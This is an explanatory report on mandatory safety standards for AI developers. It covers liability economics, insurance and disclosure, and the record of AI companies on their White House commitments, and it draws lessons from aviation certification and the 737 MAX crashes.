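# Mandatory safety standards for AI developers: precedents from aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, design options, and funding for safety research

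## What is a mandatory safety standard, and why might AI companies underinvest in safety without one?

A safety standard is a written set of requirements that a product, process or company must meet to count as acceptably safe. It is mandatory if the law requires companies to meet it, whether a legislature, a regulator or a committee of engineers wrote it. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and medical device makers have worked under mandatory standards for decades. They must show that a product is safe before anyone uses it and report what goes wrong afterwards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have worked for most of their short history under their own safety policies and promises to governments. Lawmakers have only recently begun to add binding rules.

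The case for a mandate rests on the economic argument that a company left to itself will spend too little on preventing disasters that mainly harm other people. The argument is decades old, but people who accept it in general disagree about whether it fits AI companies, because they make different assumptions about those companies' wealth, customers and rivals.

### Kinds of standard

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify standards by whether they apply to a company's planning, its actions, or the results of its work.

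A prescriptive standard, also called a technology-based standard, specifies the design or procedure that must be used. For example, a housing code might require landlords to fit a smoke alarm on every floor. Anyone can check compliance by looking for the alarms. But landlords get no credit for protecting tenants in a better way, so they have little reason to look for one.

A performance standard sets the result a firm must achieve but lets the firm choose the method. For example, an employer must keep the concentration of a hazardous chemical in workshop air below a set limit, but may do so by installing fans, using sealed machines or switching to another chemical. Firms can then find the cheapest solution. This approach works only if someone can measure the result at an affordable cost.

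A management-based standard requires a company to write, follow and document its own plan for managing risk. Food safety is a familiar example. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that require each meat and poultry plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing and identify the "critical control points" where it can remove or limit them. For each point, the plant sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do when a check fails. Inspectors may read the plan and records and take samples, but the plant does not need their approval before it starts.

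Coglianese and Lazer argue that a performance standard is adequate if the regulator can measure outcomes cheaply. If the firms in an industry are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out a good method once and prescribe it. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, because firms know far more than the regulator about their own hazards. AI development seems to meet neither condition. Its methods change quickly, and the outcome that matters most is a rare catastrophe, so regulators can't wait for it to happen to measure safety. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark classify almost all Western AI regulation to date as management-based.

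The weakness of management-based rules is that firms have no particular motive to share their superior knowledge or act on it. The rules also vary enormously in what they require. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to draw up a plan to use less of them and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but firms don't have to carry out the plan, and it is kept from the public. The federal rules on chemical accidents are much stricter, requiring written operating procedures, yearly certification and a compliance audit every three years. Regulators wrote them after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. A lawmaker who chooses a management-based standard for AI therefore still has to decide most of what it will require.

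### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Standards bodies publish most technical standards as voluntary documents. The law can make these standards binding in several ways, so a legislature that wants to mandate AI safety does not have to write the technical text itself.

The most direct way to give an existing standard legal force is incorporation by reference. A regulator names the standard in a regulation, usually in one dated edition, and firms must then follow it. If the committee later revises the standard, the old edition stays law until the regulator amends the rule, which is awkward in a fast-moving field. European product law relies heavily on a looser method, the presumption of conformity. The statute sets out broad requirements, standards bodies write the detail, and the law presumes that whoever follows a recognised standard complies with the statute. A company may meet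 the requirements another way, but must then prove that it has met them.

A buyer can also write a standard into a contract. A government with a large budget may reach most of an industry this way, though the terms bind only the firms that want the sale. Insurers have similar leverage. To get a policy from their industry's mutual insurer, American nuclear operators have to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that inspects plants (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Licence conditions are stronger still, because a company that departs from a standard named in its licence can lose the state's permission to operate.

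Courts can do the same without new legislation, by using a voluntary standard to judge whether a company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that this already gives potential legal weight to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost cargo because it had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. So a company cannot excuse carelessness by showing that its competitors are equally careless. The drawback is that a company learns which standard counted only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

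### Why a company might spend too little

Much of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. Someone who falls ill because a criminal used a model to help make a pathogen was not a customer and could not have asked for a lower price in return for the risk. The developer therefore pays the full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

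Liability law shifts some of that cost back to the company by making it pay damages, but a company cannot lose more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell modeled the consequences formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his example, a person with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 liability exactly like one that brings a $30,000 liability. An electric utility worth $100 million may likewise underspend on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage.

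Customers could press AI companies to make safer products if they understood the risks. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that customers with perfect knowledge of product risks would pay less for a dangerous product, so its maker would have the right incentives even without liability. AI customers have some of this knowledge. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, thinks the everyday reliability of chatbots is fairly transparent because reviewers and public benchmarks track how often they make things up. A business that builds a model deep into its operations has more trouble judging the risks, because the system is complex, its training data are undisclosed and it changes constantly.

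Competition can also discourage investment in safety. A developer that holds back a model for three more months of testing may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Many developers are startups running at a loss, and Trout suspects that falling behind frightens their managers more than a liability that may never arise. Companies also have less reason to fund safety research because its results spread easily to rivals who paid nothing for them. Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, described some of this pressure when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It told investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. It also said that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes'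 *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

### A worked example

Shavell's model makes the size of the problem easy to see. Suppose a firm spends x million dollars on safety, and that the chance of a disaster is

p(x) = 0.02 · e^(−0.01x)

In this invented example, a firm that spends nothing on safety has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and each additional $69 million it spends halves that chance. A disaster would cost society $100 billion, but the firm can lose at most its $5 billion in assets. Nobody knows how safety spending changes the risk for any real AI company.

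Society does best when the sum of safety spending and expected damage is as small as possible:

x + p(x) · 100,000

The first million dollars of safety spending cuts the chance of disaster by 0.02 percentage points, which avoids $20 million in expected damage. Each additional million avoids less, and spending should continue until the last million avoids just $1 million. If x is spending in millions of dollars, this happens when 20 · e^(−0.01x) = 1, or x = 100 · ln 20, which is about $300 million. The chance of disaster is then 0.1%, and the expected total cost to society falls from $2 billion to about $400 million.

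The firm does the same sum with its own loss in it:

x + p(x) · 5,000

The first million dollars the firm spends on safety reduces its expected losses by exactly one million, and each further million reduces them by less, so its cheapest choice is to spend nothing (x = 0). Its expected loss is then $100 million, whereas spending what society would want would bring its total cost to about $305 million. Managers who chose to spend nothing would be correctly serving their shareholders' financial interests.

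The gap between the firm's assets and society's loss causes the result. We can see this by changing only the assets.

| Most the firm can lose | Safety spending it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0 | 2% |
| $10 billion | $69 million | 1% |
| $50 billion | $230 million | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | $300 million | 0.1% |

The firm therefore spends exactly zero because of the chosen numbers, since $5 billion is the threshold above which the firm starts spending on safety. The shortfall depends less on those numbers. If safety money worked twice as well (an exponent of −0.02x), the $5 billion firm would spend about $35 million, while the best amount for society would be about $184 million.

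Three other assumptions matter. First, the firm is sure to pay if disaster strikes, which overstates how reliably liability law works. A firm with the full $100 billion that expected to escape judgment in 19 out of 20 disasters would behave just like the poor firm. Second, the firm knows the curve, while a real firm might be overconfident. Third, the firm cares only about the money it has now, which leaves out future profits, its reputation and any desire its staff may have to avoid hurting people.

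Trout objects to the last of these in particular. The largest insurance programmes that any single company can buy seem to stop at about $20 billion. In Trout's assessment, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a liability of that size, smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed by raising more capital. (The figures date from mid-2025, and the leading startups have grown a great deal since.) Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident, and concludes that the race for market share and the spillovers from safety research distort decisions more than any shortage of assets. That seems right for losses of $20 billion, but less so for losses of $100 billion or several times that, where even very large companies start to resemble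 the one in the example. But if the race is the main problem, making the companies richer or better insured will not fix it, and a rule that binds all the rivals at once becomes more attractive.

### Mandates compared with liability, insurance and disclosure

A mandate would require the $300 million of precautions, and the firm would comply if the expected penalty exceeded the roughly $205 million it saves by spending nothing. Other instruments might achieve the same result less intrusively. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

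Liability works well when the company understands its risks better than the state does, victims can identify who harmed them, and the company can pay. Officials then don't have to work out the right precautions. Liability is also enforced only after harm occurs, which gives the negligence rule what Shavell (2012) calls an intrinsic advantage in enforcement cost. That advantage shrinks once a suit begins, since by some estimates the system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. Strict liability, under which the injurer pays whether or not it was careless, also makes a company consider how much of a risky activity to undertake at all, which a rule about precautions usually does not.

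A negligence rule can lead a company to take due care even when its assets would cover only part of the harm it could cause, because a company that has taken due care owes nothing if disaster strikes. In the worked example, if courts set due care at $300 million, any firm with more than about $37 billion, little more than a third of the harm, would spend that sum. Under strict liability, a firm of that size would spend only $200 million. The firm with $5 billion still spends nothing, because its expected loss of $100 million is less than the $300 million that due care would cost. Courts also have to know what due care was, which is hard in a new field unless someone has written it down.

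Regulation does better when the harm exceeds the responsible company's assets or can't be traced to its source. Both are plausible for an AI catastrophe, especially if a criminal caused it using one of several similar models. The weakness of regulation is that the regulator may misjudge the risk. Suppose the regulator in the example thought the initial chance of disaster was 0.2% when it was really 2%. It would require only $69 million of spending, and the true chance would be 1%, ten times what society would want. If it instead required $1 billion, society's expected cost would be $1 billion, which is more than double the lowest achievable cost but half the cost of doing nothing. Requiring too much is the cheaper mistake here, but only because the example makes the disaster so large and leaves out whatever society loses when useful products are delayed.

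By Shavell's criteria, developers' superior knowledge of their own models favors liability, but regulation is favored by the fact that they may well be unable to pay for the worst outcomes. Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that, in such cases, using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

Insurance could in principle make liability work. If the firm in the example had to insure the whole $100 billion, and the insurer could observe its precautions and price them fairly, the firm would minimise the total cost of premiums and precautions by choosing to spend $300 million on precautions. It could not find such a policy, and would not buy one voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. With $20 billion of compulsory cover, the firm would spend about $160 million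 on precautions and the chance of disaster would be 0.4%, which is a large improvement but still well short of the target. If the insurer cannot see what the firm is doing, cover may even make the firm more careless. Trout nevertheless favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual insurer owned by the developers, and points out that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

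Disclosure rules make a company publish what it knows and leave the response to the reader. They work best when the readers are themselves at risk and can act on the information. Securities disclosure is limited in this respect because it is meant for investors. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages that Ortutay counted in Anthropic's filing, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the risk discussion concerns investors and that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. The shareholders of the firm in the example can lose only $5 billion between them, while other people bear the remaining $95 billion. A duty to publish safety information to the public would fill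 part of that gap. It might also make managers look at hazards they would rather not study, which is why Coglianese and Lazer treat some disclosure rules as an elementary form of management-based regulation.

### Do customers and reputation already reward safety?

A mandate would add cost for no benefit if AI companies invested enough in safety on their own, which is plausible for some risks. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a food company whose products make people ill will not stay in business long. Similarly, a chatbot that invents facts annoys customers and is unusable in much of banking, so a developer that fixed the problem would win a lot of business. Trout argues that competition encourages safety where accidents are frequent and customers suffer them, since that kind of safety is hard to distinguish from quality. It does much less to encourage companies to prevent rare catastrophes,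 because a company that halves a tiny and uncertain risk has nothing to show its customers.

Concern for reputation might do more to make companies invest in safety, since a catastrophe would bring ruinous publicity. But it would also damage the reputations of other companies in the industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear operators concluded that they were "hostages of each other". When an industry shares a reputation, a careless firm bears only part of the loss it causes and benefits from its competitors' caution. The nuclear operators responded by policing one another, and by Trout's account they did so unusually well. However, they began only after the accident, and they had the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke licences.

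Trout cites two signs that AI companies neglect rare disasters: press reports of hurried tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority. A more systematic record comes from the promises that companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. These included adversarial testing, sharing information about risks, and securing model weights (the numbers produced by training, which would let a thief run a copy of the model). The companies said they meant to keep these promises until regulation on the same issues came into force.

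*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government. All 16 had published what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do so anyway. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated images and sound, was raised considerably by companies that make no such models and got credit by default.

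These scores measure what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to disclose anything. A firm may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it, so the 17% is not the share of security work that companies did. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise about weights meant little for them. The wording was also so loose that two scorers working separately agreed on only 76% of their initial judgments. The scores cannot show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. The safer conclusion is that the design of the commitments made compliance hard to check. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, researchers going through their publications could not establish whether most of the 16 were protecting their models, and the White House had created no way to find out.

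## How does aviation certify aircraft before they fly, and how did that fail with the 737 MAX?

Commercial aviation also began without binding safety rules, and it was dangerous. Of the roughly 230 pilots who flew mail for the US Post Office between 1918 and 1927, 32 died in crashes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Delivering the Mail Was Once One of the Riskiest Jobs in America*. Passenger airlines could hardly get started because they had inadequate aircraft, no network of airports, no liability insurance and a sceptical public, according to Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*.

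The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, says that industry leaders urged the first federal aviation law because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without one. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs considers that not quite accurate, since manufacturers distrusted one another and often could not agree on what to ask for. But they had a commercial motive to want regulation, because a crash by one careless operator could frighten customers away from all of them, much as American nuclear operators found after Three Mile Island.

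The Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed in May 1926, gave the Department of Commerce power to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. The FAA's profile of the first regulator, *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, reports that by the end of the year an inspector had tested the first aircraft, and that new regulations set a $500 fine for owners, pilots and mechanics who failed to apply for a licence. Type Certificate No. 1 went to the Buhl Airster, an open three-seat biplane.

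### The certificates a new airliner needs

An airliner manufacturer needs three kinds of FAA approval: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the manufacturing, and an airworthiness certificate for each individual aircraft.

The type certificate is the hardest to get. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the company first briefs the agency on the design. The two sides then settle the "certification basis", the list of rules that the design must meet. If the aircraft has a feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it. The company next drafts plans for showing that it complies with each regulation, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA agrees in advance what it will accept. Formal tests begin only after this agreement. FAA inspectors compare the prototypes with the drawings and oversee the flight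 tests, but the company supplies the engineering data and does much of the testing itself.

A factory can build a good design badly, so the FAA audits a company's quality system before issuing a production certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a company with that certificate may get an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing". Under the FAA's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, an airworthiness approval means that the aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

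The FAA continues to regulate aircraft after delivery. If it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect the aircraft, repair it or change how pilots fly it. Operators may not fly an aircraft that does not comply. In an emergency the agency can ground a whole fleet within hours.

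Manufacturers usually develop new aircraft from existing ones. A company can amend an existing type certificate to cover the new version, and parts of the design that haven't changed may then stay under older rules. This avoids much repeated work, but it also gives the company a reason to present a new aircraft as a small variation on the old one.

### The one-in-a-billion requirement

The main safety rule for an airliner's systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires engineers to work out how each system could fail and what the failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the official guidance to the rule, gives numerical limits for how often failures may occur.

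A major failure significantly increases the pilots' workload or causes passengers physical distress, possibly with injuries. It should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous failure could kill or seriously injure a few people, or overload the pilots so much that they cannot be relied on to fly properly. The limit is about once in 10 million flight hours. A catastrophic failure causes multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Each way it can happen must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

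The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. They therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an airliner has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total:

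(1 in 1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The 100 was a convenient assumption. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable record, but it warns companies not to rely on the arithmetic alone. A calculation that puts the odds of a failure extremely low is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, except for a few that the FAA accepts as physically implausible or that could do so only in extremely rare conditions.

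Engineers reach such tiny probabilities by duplicating equipment. If two independent computers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. A fire or a burst tyre might destroy both computers, and both might contain the same design error, so the company also has to look for shared causes of failure.

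A design can also meet the numerical limit even though a hidden failure could leave the aircraft without a backup. In one example from the guidance, a backup part fails without warning about four times in a million hours, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. By the next check, there is a 0.4% chance that it has already failed. If the main part has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a two-and-a-half-hour flight, the chance of losing both on that flight is one in a billion, or less than half that per hour. This meets the limit, but the aircraft may fly for weeks with only the main part preventing a disaster.

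The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended the rule to deal with this. Companies must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical. In a two-part combination like this one, the chance that the hidden failure is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000. The company in the example could comply by having mechanics check the backup every 250 hours.

### Software levels

Software does not wear out, so engineers cannot estimate its failure rate from the lifetimes of parts. The FAA accepts that testing every possible state of a complex system is impossible or impractical, so it allows companies to use "development assurance" instead, a disciplined process meant to catch mistakes. The process is stricter for software whose failure would be more dangerous.

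The usual process standard for software is DO-178C, published by RTCA, an American non-profit standards organisation. American and European regulators accept it as a way to comply with their rules, though it is not law. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a company that uses the standard should meet every objective for its software's level. *DO-178C Guidance*, by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives the number of objectives for each level.

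| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 |

AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which covers the previous edition, gives fly-by-wire controls as an example of level A, fuel management as B, radio communication with air traffic control as C and the flight data recorder as D.

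An objective might be that every requirement is testable, or that engineers can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. Counting objectives understates the difference between levels, because at higher levels someone other than the author must check more of the work and the tests are more thorough. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Kierans and colleagues argue that such documentation has helped innovation in aviation by making liability more predictable. That is plausible, but they offer no comparison with a less regulated industry to support it.

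A level A program therefore does not have a measured failure rate of one in a billion. Measuring one would take far more flight hours than any company could fly. The standard gives good evidence that the program does what its specification requires, but if the specification is wrong, a program that meets it may still do the wrong thing.

Safety analysis has a further gap in how it treats pilots. It calculates the probability that a part such as a valve will fail, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to do the same for crew error. A company must check that pilots will recognise its warnings and can reasonably be expected to act in time. If so, and if the workload isn't excessive, its analysis may assume that they will, which in effect treats a fallible human response as certain.

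### How the industry learns from failures

The 1926 Act put accident investigation in the same department that certified aircraft and ran the airways. Downs notes that officials could therefore end up investigating accidents that their own work had contributed to. Congress eventually gave the job to an independent body, which since 1967 has been the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB determines the probable cause of each accident and publishes recommendations, but it cannot make anyone follow them.

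That limitation can matter for a long time. In 1999 the NTSB urged the FAA to require that airliners be able to keep flying and land after a flight control jams in any position, unless such a jam is extremely improbable. The FAA changed its rules in response in 2024. European regulators had adopted parts of the same package of reforms as early as 2003. Before then, the FAA had been dealing with some of the same problems through special conditions for individual designs.

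Accident investigators see only the cases that end badly. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

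The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, then passes on warnings and makes the reports available for research. The FAA pays for the system and encourages people to use it by normally waiving the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because people choose what to report, the number of reports doesn't show how often a given mistake happens, but a single report may be enough to expose a confusing chart.

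Regulators have also tried to make companies look for hazards before anything goes wrong. A safety management system is a company's formal process for identifying hazards, deciding which need action and checking whether the action worked. A rule that requires one is a management-based standard, so a company may produce the paperwork without changing much. The FAA first required large airlines to have these systems, and its *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and the main aircraft manufacturers.

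### How much of the improvement is due to regulation?

Flying has become much safer. MIT News' *Study*, which covers work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, reports that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell 39-fold over about half a century, roughly halving every decade.

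Barnett credits a combination of technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and NTSB, and does not try to separate their effects. Any division of the credit would be somewhat arbitrary. Airlines would have wanted some of the technology without any rule, such as jet engines, which are much more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and radar, which lets controllers keep aircraft apart in cloud. But regulators also made useful inventions compulsory. After the 1974 crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device, invented by an engineer, that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

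MIT News reports that deaths per boarding in 2018–2022 were 36.5 times as high in the group of countries with the worst records as in the group with the best. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, which American and European authorities certified, so type certification can't explain most of the gap. Maintenance, training, airports, air traffic control and national oversight probably explain more of it, along with wealth, which affects all of them.

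At the fatality rates of the second half of 1929, according to Time, a person who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled American services could expect to be killed in the 106th year, compared with the 37th year on sightseeing trips and other casual flights.

Certification may still contribute a good deal to safety, but its effect is hard to measure because every large airliner in service has gone through it, so there is no uncertified fleet to compare with. The clearest evidence of its value may come from its failure with the 737 MAX.

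### The 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit its best-selling 737 with larger, more efficient engines to compete with a new version of the Airbus A320. It chose to amend the original 737's 1967 type certificate again. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the new model, the 737 MAX, without training in a flight simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was needed.

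The new engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

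Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as a major failure in normal flight and as hazardous only in an extreme manoeuvre. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds, as they would other unwanted movements of the tail. Its simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not a sensor failure, which would also set off a stick shaker and several misleading warnings. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

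In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time rather than 0.6, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. Some FAA engineers responsible for the safety analysis did not know about the change. Boeing also asked the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The FAA certified the first version of the MAX in March 2017.

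On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a wrongly calibrated sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots, who had never heard of it, tried to work out what was happening. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off. By then the pilots knew of MCAS and cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing's instructions required. The aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died, bringing the total to 346.

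Certification is supposed to produce an aircraft that ordinary crews can handle when a part fails, and Boeing had justified its design by assuming that they could. Some defenders of Boeing blamed the airlines, and better pilots or mechanics might well have prevented one or both crashes. Indonesian investigators found problems with Lion Air's maintenance, and a different crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault the night before it crashed, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit. American investigators thought their Ethiopian counterparts had paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

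Boeing delivered nearly 400 MAX aircraft in the 22 months before the second crash. If deliveries were steady and each aircraft flew ten hours a day, the fleet had flown roughly 1.3 million hours. MCAS is known to have malfunctioned on three flights, or about once in 430,000 hours. The hardware therefore met the limit for a major failure, the rating Boeing used, but its failure rate was more than 2,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic rating would also have forced Boeing to redesign the system, because it relied on one sensor and that rating bans single points of failure.

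### Who was checking?

The FAA has never had enough staff to check every detail of an airliner, so for decades it has appointed people in the industry to do some of the work. In 2009 it began allowing Boeing to run its own certification unit. Boeing paid and managed the unit's members, who checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. As the MAX project went on, the FAA delegated more and more of the work, including the assessment of MCAS.

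Delegation has advantages because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any government inspector, and a regulator that tried to check everything might do it badly. The danger is that their employer may pressure them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit's members who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

It is less clear that FAA staff would have stopped MCAS if they had kept the work. They had documents describing the system, but its low hazard rating gave them little reason to study it closely. They also lacked important information. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training a new model requires. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. A regulator that relies on a company's account of the hazards can make mistakes even when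 the regulator's staff do all the checking.

The FAA also misjudged the risk after the first crash. It issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency thought the reminder would reduce the risk enough until the software was fixed. After the second crash, China and then most other countries grounded the aircraft. The FAA followed on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash.

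### What has changed since

The MAX returned to service in the United States at the end of 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots. Crews must train for it in a simulator.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command and would be dangerous if it failed. The FAA must approve each company employee who certifies on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with those employees. The FAA also may not delegate work on critical new design features until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

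Some of the changes took years. In April 2024, the FAA extended its requirement for safety management systems to manufacturers, giving them about three years to comply. In August, it published the guidance the law had called for on documenting failures and pilots' response times. The guidance still allows an analysis to assume that pilots will respond correctly, an assumption Boeing had checked poorly. But the company first has to check with specialists, and in complex cases with simulator or flight tests, that the assumption is reasonable.

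The reforms did not prevent a manufacturing failure in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 over Oregon because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died. The design was sound, but the aircraft did not match it, which the production and airworthiness certificates are supposed to prevent. The following month, experts appointed under the 2020 law reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. The FAA limited production of the MAX. It had already taken back responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing's staff resume the work in alternate weeks.

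### Certifying machine learning

Machine learning undermines the usual way of checking aircraft software. Under DO-178C, engineers trace every piece of code to a requirement and show that their tests have exercised it. The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive, so a single test may exercise nearly all of it. But the network's behaviour also depends on millions of numbers set in training, and engineers can't trace any one of them to a requirement. A system that recognises runways from camera images might pass every test of its code and still mistake a wet motorway for a runway.

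European regulators have gone furthest in working out an alternative. EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. Level 1 systems assist a human, level 2 systems work alongside one, and level 3 systems act largely or wholly on their own. According to *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025), EASA issued a first roadmap in 2020, guidance for level 1 in 2021, and a draft that added level 2 in 2023, and it plans to cover level 3 in 2028. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on how to turn the guidance into formal specifications.

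EASA has proposed "learning assurance" in place of tracing code. The company defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as weather, light and runway types. It then has to show that its training data represent those conditions and that the trained system works on data it has not seen. Much of the evidence for safety therefore concerns the data rather than the code. This is a sensible response, but the company must still argue that it has thought of all the conditions that matter, which is difficult for the rare ones that cause accidents.

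The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, which are much harder to certify because the approved design keeps changing. Kierans and colleagues write that the agency treats AI as a tool rather than an autonomous entity and wants a clear division between human and automated responsibilities. They doubt that either regulator has done enough about over-reliance on AI.

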